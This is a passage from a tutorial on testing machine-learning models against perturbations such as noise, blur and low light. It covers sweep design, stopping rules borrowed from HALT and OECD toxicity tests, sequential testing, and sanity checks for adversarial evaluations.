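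Beyond the last measurement, the curve reflects the formula more than the model. The cancer-death fit has a ceiling of 242, but the curve reaches only 94 at the strongest noise tested and would not come within 5% of the ceiling until a strength of about 2.7. No measurement shows the error levelling off. The MNIST ceiling is more credible because the curve has almost reached it by x = 1. That ceiling corresponds to an error score of about 0.43, close to the 0.45 that a model would get by giving every digit a probability of 10%. A tester can check how far to trust a formula by refitting it without the third of the measurements taken at the strongest perturbations and seeing how well it predicts them.

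### When a stronger perturbation does less harm

A fitted Gompertz curve can only rise, but measured curves sometimes fall. *LIBERO-MOR* audits these reversals. Chen and colleagues applied 22 perturbations at three levels and ran each policy 200 times per level, on 40 tasks with five random seeds each. They flag a reversal whenever the success rate rises from one level to the next, however slightly. For five of the policies, 39 of the 110 curves contain at least one reversal.

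| Policy and perturbation | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA, motion blur | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, image compression | 70.0 | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, missing readings of the arm's own position | 59.5 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| TBD-VLA, shadow | 65.0 | 71.5 | 66.5 |
| π0.5, extra objects in the scene | 75.5 | 82.0 | 93.0 |

UniVLA's reversal is a difference of a single run. Chen and colleagues attribute small reversals to sampling variation, interactions with particular tasks, or lucky side effects along the arm's path. A stronger disturbance can also lead the robot into different situations. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing matched runs to find where the difference arises, and they do not take a reversal as proof that the levels are in the wrong order.

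π0.5 has a baseline of 97% and loses 21.5 points with one extra object, 15 with three and 4 with five. With a tolerance of 5 points, it would fail with one or three extra objects and pass with five. Its tolerated range ends before the first extra object, whatever the reason it loses less with more of them.

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. If each level counts as a separate sample, the rise for OpenVLA-OFT is 1 point with a 95% interval of about ±9.5, so it may well be due to chance. The rise for π0.5 from one object to five is 17.5 points, with an interval of about ±7. But the audit contains 308 comparisons between neighbouring levels, and even if every curve were flat, about eight would show a rise outside the 95% interval by chance. A tester who picks out the most striking reversal should therefore repeat the test at both levels with new inputs or seeds.

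The scale may also be badly ordered. All seven policies did better with five extra objects than with three, which suggests a cause in the scenes themselves. The software places the objects so that they do not collide, and perhaps five of them end up further from the arm's path than three do. Measuring how much of the path or the view the objects block at each level would settle this. The scale for missing position readings is more obviously flawed, because the kind of disturbance changes along with the amount. At level 1 the software drops 10% of the readings and repeats the previous value, while at levels 2 and 3 it replaces 50% and 100% of them with zeros.

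The tester can check a scale by measuring the perturbed inputs without running the model. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, using three measures to compare clean images with their degraded copies on pixel values, structure and perceived similarity. In a set of corruptions modelled on ImageNet-C, the levels were unevenly spaced, and for some corruptions the measures rose only weakly or irregularly. If such a measure reverses at the same level as the model's performance, the scale is probably the cause.

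*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) builds this check into a benchmark for software that looks for missing people in drone photographs. Each corruption has a declared image statistic, such as contrast, whose average over 20 test images must move in one direction across three levels. Eight of the nine corruptions pass. The exception is rain, which has no usable statistic because the streaks add sharp edges while the accompanying haze blurs them. A statistic can pass without predicting how much the corruption affects detection. Smoke and dust at level 3 have almost the same contrast, 0.0475 and 0.0489, but one detector found 39% of the people through smoke and 6% through dust.

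If a reversal survives both checks, it may be real. Moderate noise can help a system with a threshold detect weak signals. *Stochastic Resonance Improves the Detection of Low Contrast Images* (2025) describes this effect, called stochastic resonance, as a bell-shaped curve of performance against noise. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) reports something similar in networks that keep only the sign of each weight. Adding moderate noise to the weights before taking the signs raised accuracy, while strong noise lowered it almost to chance. Noise much smaller than the spread of the weights had no benefit, as expected, since it rarely changes a sign. A real effect should reappear on new inputs, form a smooth hump when the tester tries more strengths near it, and change as the proposed mechanism predicts.

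The tester should also count new errors and corrected errors separately, because corrections can hide new errors in the overall accuracy. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that stronger corruption moved some wrong answers towards the correct one but did more damage to answers that had been right. It interprets the gains as instability rather than recovery.

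A smooth average can also hide reversals in individual results. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, reports that average error rises with severity for all 23 corruptions, but cautions that this may not hold for every image or model.

### From many inputs to one figure

When every input has its own crossing point, the tester has to decide how to combine them. Suppose ten images keep their correct label up to these strengths:

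0.02, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.20, 0.25, 0.75.

The mean failure point is 0.20, but seven of the ten images fail before that. If the last image failed at 1.75 instead of 0.75, the mean would rise to 0.30 even though the other nine had not changed. The median, 0.145, describes a typical image, but half of the images fail before it. None of the ten fails before the minimum, 0.02, but that value depends on a single image and can only decrease as the tester adds more.

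A low quantile is a compromise. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, let the user choose the share q of correctly classified inputs that may fail. If ε* is the crossing point of a randomly chosen input, the *robustness margin* is the strength ε_q for which

P(ε* < ε_q) = q.

For q = 20%, two of the ten images may fail. The two smallest values are 0.02 and 0.09, so the margin is the next value, 0.11. Eight images keep their label at 0.11, and at most seven do at any higher strength. For q = 10%, the margin is 0.09. Ten images are too few to measure a failure share of 5%, because one failure is already 10% of them.

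The margin is found by fixing the share of failures and looking up the strength on a worst-case curve, the reverse of the usual reading. This is similar to setting a tolerance on accuracy, except that the share is calculated only over images the model classified correctly before perturbation. If a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 images right, a 5% share allows 46 failures, while a tolerance of 5 percentage points allows 50.

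Kielhöfer and colleagues give two ways to calculate a confidence interval. The first uses positions in the sorted list and makes no assumption about the distribution. With 100 images and q = 5%, its 95% interval runs from the 2nd smallest value to the 11th. The second assumes that the logarithms of the crossing points follow a bell curve. This usually gives a narrower interval, but it can be misleading if the assumption is wrong.

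A test of both methods on three MNIST networks used a verifier to find how large a change each image could withstand. One network had the largest average crossing point of the networks in an earlier study, and another had the largest minimum. At q = 5% these two had equal margins, and both beat the third. Comparing them by average or by minimum would have ranked one above the other, although they are equally good for a user who can accept 5% failures. The order could change at another value of q.

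For each sample size, they drew 1,000 random samples and recorded how often the intervals identified the better network. The method based on sorted positions needed at least 200 images to do so reliably, and the bell-curve method needed about 100. With fewer than 20 images, the sorted-position method often rated one of the two equal networks as better. This happens partly because, with ten images, there is a 60% chance that all of them lie above the true 5% point, which makes the interval start too high. It takes 72 images to have a 97.5% chance that at least one lies below that point.

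Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend adding images until the two intervals no longer overlap. This saves computation, but they did not measure in their experiment how much repeated checks increase the risk of error, so the tester should confirm the result on a fresh set of images.

### What to report

A reader needs enough information to repeat the test and apply a different tolerance. The table shows a record for the invented classifier under random noise.

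| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | version, training seed, image preprocessing |
| Perturbation | Gaussian noise on every pixel, with results below 0 or above 1 set to those limits |
| Strength scale | standard deviation of the noise, for pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Deviation measure | drop in accuracy on the same 1,000 images, one noise draw each; baseline 92.0% |
| Tolerance | 5 points, because the service needs 87% |
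| Last clear pass | 0.15, with a drop of 2.6 points (95% interval 0.7 to 4.5) |
| Undecided | 0.20, with a drop of 4.3 points (2.2 to 6.4) |
| First clear failure | 0.25, with a drop of 7.9 points (5.6 to 10.2) |
| Strengths tested | 0.05 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05, then 0.40 and 0.50 |
| Strengths not tested | everything between those values and above 0.50 |

The classifier stayed within a 5-point drop at the three tested strengths up to 0.15 and exceeded it at 0.25. Calling it "robust to noise up to 0.20" would overstate the result, because the 0.20 step is undecided. If the tester ended a sweep early, they should also record where and why.

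The model entry has to be exact. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that networks that differ only in their training seed can differ greatly in the robustness that a verifier can prove. Settings outside the network also matter, such as the confidence threshold a detector must exceed to report an object. Vinaykumar and Kamasani choose this threshold on clean images and keep it fixed. Choosing a new one for each corruption would overstate the detector's performance in the field, where nobody can adjust the threshold during a search.

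Vinaykumar and Kamasani also store the raw predictions, code version, settings, seed and time with every result. Such records help when something goes wrong. Chen and colleagues found that some results for two policies carried the identifier of an older test list. They matched these runs to the current list, kept them and disclosed the discrepancy.

### Comparing the range with conditions in use

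The user's next step is to find out how often the perturbation exceeds the range in practice. Suppose a camera's noise is about 0.05 on 70% of evenings, 0.15 on 27% and 0.25 on 3%. With the drops from the invented table, the average loss is

0.70 × 0.4 + 0.27 × 2.6 + 0.03 × 7.9 = 1.2 points.

The average is well within the 5-point tolerance, but the classifier exceeds it on 3% of evenings. If the classifier has to stay within tolerance every evening, the operator needs a better camera or a fallback for those evenings.

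Physical units make this comparison much easier. *AegisBench* states its low-light levels in photographic stops, each of which halves the light. At a loss of 4.5 stops, equivalent to dim dusk, none of the three detectors found anyone in either of two collections of drone photographs. An agency can measure the light at the hour it expects to fly and see how close the reading is to that level. Such failures are hard to notice during a search, because a frame with no detections looks the same whether the ground is empty or the detector has stopped working.

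The simulated perturbation also has to resemble the real one. The software failed in real darkness as it had in simulated darkness, finding 2 of 759 people in 300 real night photographs. Extra training on milder simulated darkness raised the share of people found at the darkest simulated level by 6 to 19 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over to the real photographs. A wider range in simulation may therefore mean only that the model has learned to handle the simulated perturbation.

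For similar reasons, NRTK's *Validation and Trust* describes its perturbations as indicative and advises against using them for precise predictions or as the only validation of a model. In February 2026 its developers were still comparing them with real degraded images. They caution that applying blur and then noise in software may differ from the two effects occurring together in a camera. A tester can sensibly use a simulated range to identify the conditions near its end and then collect real images under those conditions.

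The range for one perturbation is a poor predictor of the range for another. On one of the two collections, the drone detectors lost at most 11% of their detections in the heaviest rain but all of their detections in low light. OpenVLA-OFT completed 61% of its tasks when the instruction was mildly reworded and 0.5% when it contained one irrelevant extra clause. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), language models' accuracy averaged 74% on clean questions and less than 40% at the highest rate of typing errors, but stayed close to the baseline when filler text was inserted.

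Becker and colleagues compare two published perturbations called "Gaussian Blur", both with levels from 1 to 5, and find that the same level number corresponds to different amounts of blur. A user who reads a range stated as "blur up to level 3" therefore has to look up which software produced the blur. The user also needs a separate sweep for motion blur or an out-of-focus lens.

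## When to stop a test early

Testing a model against noise, blur and poor light takes a separate sweep for each, and much of a sweep may lie far beyond the tolerance. The tester can save work by ending a sweep before the highest planned strength, or by ending the measurement at one strength before running every input. Ending the sweep early leaves the results at higher strengths unknown, while ending a measurement early makes the result at that strength less certain. The two decisions therefore need separate rules, and the tester should fix both before the test starts to avoid the temptation to stop as soon as the results look convenient.

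### A tolerance and a stop limit

An ascending sweep can use two limits. A strength passes if the deviation stays within the tolerance T, and the sweep ends when the deviation reaches the *stop limit* L, which is set well above T.

1. Measure the deviation at each strength in turn, starting with the smallest.
2. When the deviation first exceeds T, record the bracket and carry on.
3. End the sweep when the deviation exceeds L, or at the highest planned strength.
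4. Repeat the measurements at both ends of the bracket on fresh data.

Suppose the tester of the invented image classifier plans steps of 0.01 up to 0.50, with a tolerance of 5 points and a stop limit of 15. Accuracy drops by 14 points at 0.30 and by 31 at 0.40. Linear interpolation gives a drop of 15.7 points at 0.31, which is above the stop limit. Ending the sweep there saves 19 of the 50 measurements. Stopping at the tolerance would end the sweep at 0.21 and save 29.

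The ten extra measurements protect against a false crossing. In the earlier example with a standard error of 1 point, a sweep that stopped at the first measurement outside tolerance had a 44% chance of ending at 0.20 or below. With a stop limit of 15, a measurement would have to be wrong by more than ten standard errors to end the sweep that early. Noise can still end the sweep a step or two early, at 0.29 or 0.30, but only after the sweep has passed the crossing point.

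The extra measurements also show how steeply the drop grows. A tester who stops at 0.21 knows that the drop there is 5.1 points, but not whether it is 8 or 40 at 0.25. The sweep takes fewer extra measurements when the curve is steeper. If the drop jumped to 40 points at 0.22, the sweep would end after one.

The stop limit should be at least three or four standard errors above the tolerance, and high enough that a few measurements fall between the two. It also has to lie below the curve's ceiling, or it will never end the sweep. Three times the tolerance is a reasonable starting point if there is no other basis for choosing a value.

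### Reasons to stop

The best reason to stop is that the tester has already bracketed the crossing point and the user needs nothing else. Saving time is a weaker reason when each run is quick. Nineteen more runs of a small classifier may take only a few minutes, so the tester might as well finish the curve, but the same number of three-hour river simulations would take 57 hours. Extreme settings can also make each run slower, because a simulation may need shorter time steps to follow a faster flow.

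Sometimes the outputs become meaningless. A simulation may return negative water depths, or a language model may repeat one word until it reaches its length limit. The deviation formula still gives a number for these outputs, and that number may be below the stop limit. The tester therefore needs a separate rule, such as ending the sweep when more than 10% of outputs are unusable.

A test on a physical system can also damage it. A robot arm that receives distorted commands can hit its own base, and after that no measurement on the arm will be comparable with its baseline.

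### Operating limits and destruct limits

Hardware engineers plan for damage in *highly accelerated life testing* (HALT). They expose a few prototypes to heat, cold and vibration far beyond normal use, raising the stress in steps until something fails. They then return the stress to its normal level and check whether the product works again, according to Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers. The stress that caused the failure is an *operating limit* if the product recovers and a *destruct limit* if it doesn't. Slides from the University of Alabama in Huntsville give a reboot as an example of an operational failure and a total stop as an example of a destruct failure.

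Definitions of the operating limit vary, as they do for crossing points. ESPEC's *Glossary of Reliability Terms* defines it as the stress level before the failure. Suppose a circuit board works at −40 °C, fails at −50 °C and recovers when warmed up. Its lower operating limit is −40 °C by ESPEC's definition, but −50 °C if the limit is defined as the level at which the board fails.

Running the less destructive tests first limits the damage. DES's *What Is A Typical HALT Procedure?* describes five stages at one test laboratory. In the first, engineers start at 10 °C and lower the temperature in steps of 10 °C to find the lower operating limit. They do not aim to destroy anything at this stage, although the operating and destruct limits sometimes coincide. They usually find the destruct limits in the third to fifth stages. When few prototypes are available, Accendo Reliability advises checking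 for some margin under every stress before increasing any stress until a prototype fails.

Someone testing a robot can finish every sweep that won't damage the hardware before starting any that might. After the first failure, the tester should set the perturbation back to zero and measure the baseline again to check that it hasn't changed. A frozen network always passes this check, but an agent with memory may not, and may need to be restored from a saved copy.

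In highly accelerated life testing (HALT), engineers want to find weaknesses, so when a part fails they patch or replace it and continue to higher stress. A tester looking for a model's tolerated range can't do this, because a repaired model is a new model and needs a new sweep from the baseline.

Engineers also leave a margin when they use the limits. According to CALCE's *Explanation of the Stress Tests*, from a reliability centre at the University of Maryland, standards suggest screening manufactured units at 80% to 85% of the operating temperature limits found in HALT. (A percentage of a temperature depends on where the scale puts zero. If the limit is 100 °C, 80% of it is 80 °C, but the same calculation in Fahrenheit gives about 76 °C. A strength scale that starts at the baseline avoids this problem.)

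### The stopping rules of a toxicity test

OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), an international guideline known as Test Guideline 425, has an ethical reason for stopping early, since every trial uses an animal. The aim is to estimate the LD50, the dose that would kill half of the animals. The laboratory runs a staircase, usually giving one rat a dose every 48 hours. It multiplies the dose by 3.2 after a survival and divides it by 3.2 after a death. The test ends as soon as one of these conditions holds:

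- three animals in a row survive the highest dose allowed
- the outcome alternates between survival and death through six animals in a row
- at least four animals have followed the first change of outcome, and the results fit the current estimate sufficiently better than they fit alternative values.

The last condition usually takes four to six animals after the first change, and the laboratory never tests more than 15 in all. How a test ends also affects what the laboratory can report. If the animals survived the highest dose, the laboratory reports only that the LD50 is above that dose. If every death occurred at a higher dose than every survival, the LD50 lies between the two groups. In most other cases, the laboratory calculates an estimate and a confidence interval. A sweep can similarly end with "at least S", a bracket or a fitted crossing point.

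The OECD cautions that the actual confidence level differs somewhat from the reported one because the results determine when the test stops.

The guideline also allows a single trial to be ended early. If an animal is dying or in severe distress, the laboratory kills it humanely and counts it as a death. A tester could likewise end a hopeless run of a model and count it as a failure, for instance after an agent has repeated the same action 100 times. The tester has to define "hopeless" beforehand, or the definition may depend on which model is under test.

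### Ending the measurement at one strength

A test can stop early once the remaining trials cannot change the result. In OECD's limit test at 5,000 mg per kilogram of body weight, the laboratory doses at most five animals and concludes that the LD50 is above that dose if at least three survive. If the first three survive, the laboratory does not dose the other two.

If at most 50 of 1,000 inputs may fail, the test can stop at the 51st failure, because the model is already out of tolerance. At a true failure rate of 20%, that happens after about 255 inputs. Stopping this way works only if later inputs can't cancel earlier failures. It doesn't work for a limit on the drop in accuracy, because the drop can shrink again when noise corrects some of the model's errors.

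A *sequential test* ends much sooner but carries a small risk of error. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Abraham Wald developed the theory for testing military equipment during the Second World War. He published it in a 1947 book, also titled *Sequential Analysis*.

Suppose an agent needs an hour for each task, and the tester is working through tasks that it completed without the perturbation. The tester chooses two failure rates, 5% as acceptable and 20% as clearly too high. The tester also chooses two error rates. Here α is the chance of rejecting a model that fails 5% of the time, β is the chance of accepting one that fails 20% of the time, and both are 5%. After k tasks with f failures, the ratio

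Λ = (0.20/0.05)^f × (0.80/0.95)^(k − f) = 4^f × 0.842^(k − f)

shows how much more probable these results are at a failure rate of 20% than at 5%. Each failure multiplies Λ by 4, and each pass multiplies it by 0.842. The approximate boundaries, as given in Auburn University's *Sequential AcceptanceTesting*, are

A = (1 − β)/α = 0.95/0.05 = 19 and B = β/(1 − α) = 0.05/0.95 = 0.053.

The tester stops the test and judges the model beyond tolerance when Λ reaches 19, or within tolerance when Λ falls to 0.053. Between these values, the tester runs another task.

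Two failures at the start give Λ = 16, which is not quite enough to stop the test. A third consecutive failure raises Λ to 64, and the test stops with a result of "beyond tolerance". Eighteen passes without a failure give Λ = 0.842¹⁸ = 0.045, and the test stops with a result of "within tolerance". The table shows where other sequences end.

| Failures so far | Ends as beyond tolerance if they occur within | Ends as within tolerance after |
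|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 18 tasks |
| 1 | n/a | 27 tasks |
| 2 | n/a | 36 tasks |
| 3 | the first 10 tasks | 45 tasks |
| 4 | the first 19 tasks | 54 tasks |
| 5 | the first 28 tasks | 63 tasks |

Accendo Reliability presents the same kind of test as two parallel lines on a chart of failures (f) against trials (k). For these rates, the tester stops and records "within tolerance" when f ≤ 0.110k − 1.89, or "beyond tolerance" when f ≥ 0.110k + 1.89. The tester can draw the lines in advance and needs no further calculation.

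By Wald's approximation, the sequential test takes about 28 tasks on average if the true failure rate is 5% and about 19 if it is 20%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 50 tasks and allows at most five failures. The sequential test saves about 22 hours on a good model and 31 on a bad one. A single run can take much longer than the average, so the tester should set a maximum, such as 100 tasks, and record the step as undecided if the test reaches it.

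A verdict of "within" is good evidence against a failure rate of 20%, but a model that fails 10% of tasks still gets this verdict about 60% of the time. A user who cannot accept a failure rate above 5% should make 5% the upper rate. With 2% as the lower rate, the test then needs at least 95 passes to reach a verdict of "within", and it takes about 218 tasks on average for a model that fails 2% of tasks.

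A sequential test also gives no useful estimate of the deviation. If it stops after three failures in three tasks, the observed failure rate is 100%, which should not be plotted on a curve. Sequential tests suit strengths that are clearly safe or clearly harmful. Near the crossing point, where the tester wants a precise value, a fixed number of inputs is usually better.

### Random order and repeated looks

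The error rates of a sequential test hold only if the inputs come in random order. Suppose a file of 1,000 tasks is sorted by topic. If the agent fails 50 of them (5%) and those all come first, the test stops after three tasks with a verdict of "beyond tolerance". If the agent fails 200 (20%) and those all come last, the test stops after 18 tasks with a verdict of "within tolerance". Both verdicts are wrong, and rerunning the test in the same order would produce them again.

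If the inputs are in random order and the failure rate is 5%, the first three will all fail in about 1 in 8,000 tests. At a failure rate of 20%, there is a 1.8% chance that the first 18 will all pass. These probabilities depend on random order, so the tester should shuffle the inputs before the first measurement and record the seed. The OECD guideline also requires the laboratory to select its animals at random.

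Computing an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every batch, and stopping when the whole interval lies on one side of the tolerance, raises the chance of a wrong verdict because each check is another opportunity for error. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the true drop is exactly 5 points, so that any clear verdict is an error. With equal batches, the chance of at least one such error grows as follows.

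| Looks at the interval | Chance of a false verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

A tester who kept adding data forever would be certain to get a false verdict eventually, but Wald's boundaries already account for a check after every input. In the example, neither error rate can exceed 1/19, or 5.3%, and their sum cannot exceed 10%.

### A huge deviation at the first step

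If the classifier loses 60 points at a noise strength of 0.01, the smallest in the sweep, the tester will learn little from higher strengths and should stop to check whether the loss is real. The same doubt arose in the robot tests by Chen and colleagues, where barely visible changes caused large losses.

The checks go from the baseline outwards.

1. Run the baseline again without the perturbation code. If accuracy is no longer 92%, the model or the data have changed.
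2. Run the perturbation code with its strength set to zero. If accuracy is now 32%, the code is doing harm that has nothing to do with noise.
3. Look at some perturbed inputs. Noise of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the code adds 2.55 to pixels that run from 0 to 1, it destroys the image.
4. Compare the labels with the images. If the code shuffles the images but not the labels, a classifier with ten classes scores about 10%. If it numbers the classes from 1 when the model numbers them from 0, the score is close to zero.

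Published code needs these checks too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 versions of programs that search for damaging perturbations. Some crashed because of faults such as label-index bugs, and faults that don't cause a crash are harder to notice.

If the checks find nothing wrong, the tester should restart at a much smaller strength. When every dose appears to be above the LD50, OECD recommends starting again at least two steps below the lowest dose that killed an animal. Two steps of 3.2 reduce the strength about tenfold, so the classifier's next strength would be 0.001. This measurement also helps check the code, because a loss that stays at 60 points when the noise is ten times weaker probably has a cause other than the noise.

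### What an early stop hides

Stopping early can hide a later recovery. The robot policy π0.5 lost 21.5 points with one extra object but only 4 points with five. A stop limit of 15 points would have ended the sweep at one extra object. The tolerated range would have been the same, but the tester would have missed the recovery, which was a sign that something was odd about the scenes or the scale.

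Stopping early also prevents comparisons of whole curves. Scionis and colleagues rank models by area, measured up to the strength at which no model in the pool labels any image correctly. A sweep that ends at a 15-point drop covers only the beginning of that range, and it ends at a different strength for each model. Stopping early also saves little in worst-case tests that find the smallest perturbation that causes a failure on each image.

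The most serious loss from stopping early is a check on the test itself. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Nicholas Carlini and others, recommends extending the curve until the search for damaging perturbations succeeds on every input. With no limit on the change, a search can always succeed by turning the image into a picture of something else. If it fails, the search is at fault. The guide gives the example of letting every pixel change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which can turn any image an even grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. A success rate that falls when larger changes are allowed also suggests a flaw in the search.

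*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) shows how useful this check can be. AI-Guardian is a defence for image classifiers. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when pixels could change by 2.0, twice the whole range from black to white. This result was impossible, because a change of 1.0 can turn any image into any other. Several of their curves also showed attack success falling as the allowed change grew. The 2023 paper's attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0%, and with changes of up to 0.25 it produced the attacker's chosen label 92% of the time. The flaw in the original evaluation would have been much harder to see if the developers had tested only small changes.

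The 2019 guide says that the common mistakes would probably change, and later work added more direct checks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six indicators that automatically detect when a search has gone wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) recommends building a version of the model that is vulnerable by design and running the same search on it. If the search finds no failure there, it is too weak to support a claim about the real model. This check tests the search at the strength the tester cares about, whereas success at an enormous strength shows only that the search is not completely broken.

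Cinà and colleagues found that the choice of software can weaken a search. On CIFAR-10, one search algorithm scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library, where 100% means matching the best result of all the searches. A tester using the ART version could report a much wider tolerated range for the same model.

Ending a sweep with a very strong perturbation checks that the noise is reaching the classifier. This check matters most when the classifier passes at every planned strength, because the code may have been testing the clean images all along. It matters less when the sweep stopped early because the classifier lost 15 points, since that drop already shows the noise is reaching it.

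### A few probes beyond the stop

The tester can recover most of the information lost by stopping early by measuring a few widely spaced strengths beyond the stopping point. For the classifier, these *probes* could be at 0.40, 0.50 and 1.00. The first two give drops of 31 and 52 points, which show the rough shape of the rest of the curve. The third should bring accuracy close to chance, and if accuracy is still 80%, something is wrong with the test. The sweep and the probes take 34 measurements, compared with 50 for the original plan, which did not go beyond 0.50.

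The tester should choose the probes before the sweep. If a probe gives a smaller deviation than the strength where the sweep stopped, the tester should repeat it on fresh data and then test more strengths around it. Probes can still miss a recovery that fits between them. The probes here would miss a recovery from 0.42 to 0.47, so the tester can't claim that the deviation stays high throughout.

This seems a better default than stopping completely or measuring every strength, as long as the extra runs are safe. If they could damage a prototype robot, the tester can do them in a simulator or leave them until the end, when losing the prototype matters less.

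### Recording the untested strengths

The record should list untested strengths separately from passes and failures. OECD's guideline uses the code U, for "unnecessary", to mark animals that the laboratory did not need to dose. The classifier's record up to 0.50 could look like this.

| Noise strengths | Number of strengths | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.20 | 20 | measured, within tolerance |
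| 0.21 to 0.31 | 11 | measured, beyond tolerance |
| 0.32 to 0.39 and 0.41 to 0.49 | 17 | not tested, stop limit of 15 points exceeded at 0.31 |
| 0.40 and 0.50 | 2 | measured as probes, beyond tolerance |

Entering the 17 untested strengths as failures would put 30 failures on record when the tester observed only 13. Copying the last measured drop, 15.7 points, into the gaps would give a figure far too low for strength 0.45. Leaving the cells empty is risky because some software reads an empty cell as a drop of zero, which would turn an untested strength into a perfect pass.

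A tester can sometimes deduce a failure without measuring it. In a worst-case test, for example, a failure at one strength implies a failure at every higher one. The tester should record such a failure as "inferred" so that readers can check the reasoning. A run that crashed or timed out needs its own entry, since the tester attempted it and got no result.

Stopping some models early also distorts averages across models. Suppose ten models start a sweep, and seven have reached the stop limit by strength 0.40. The other three lose 8, 10 and 12 points at that strength, an average of 10. If the seven would have lost 40 points each, the average for all ten would be 31. The average loss among the remaining models can therefore fall as the perturbation gets stronger, because the weakest models have dropped out. A chart of these averages should show the number of models at each strength, or end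 where the first model stopped.
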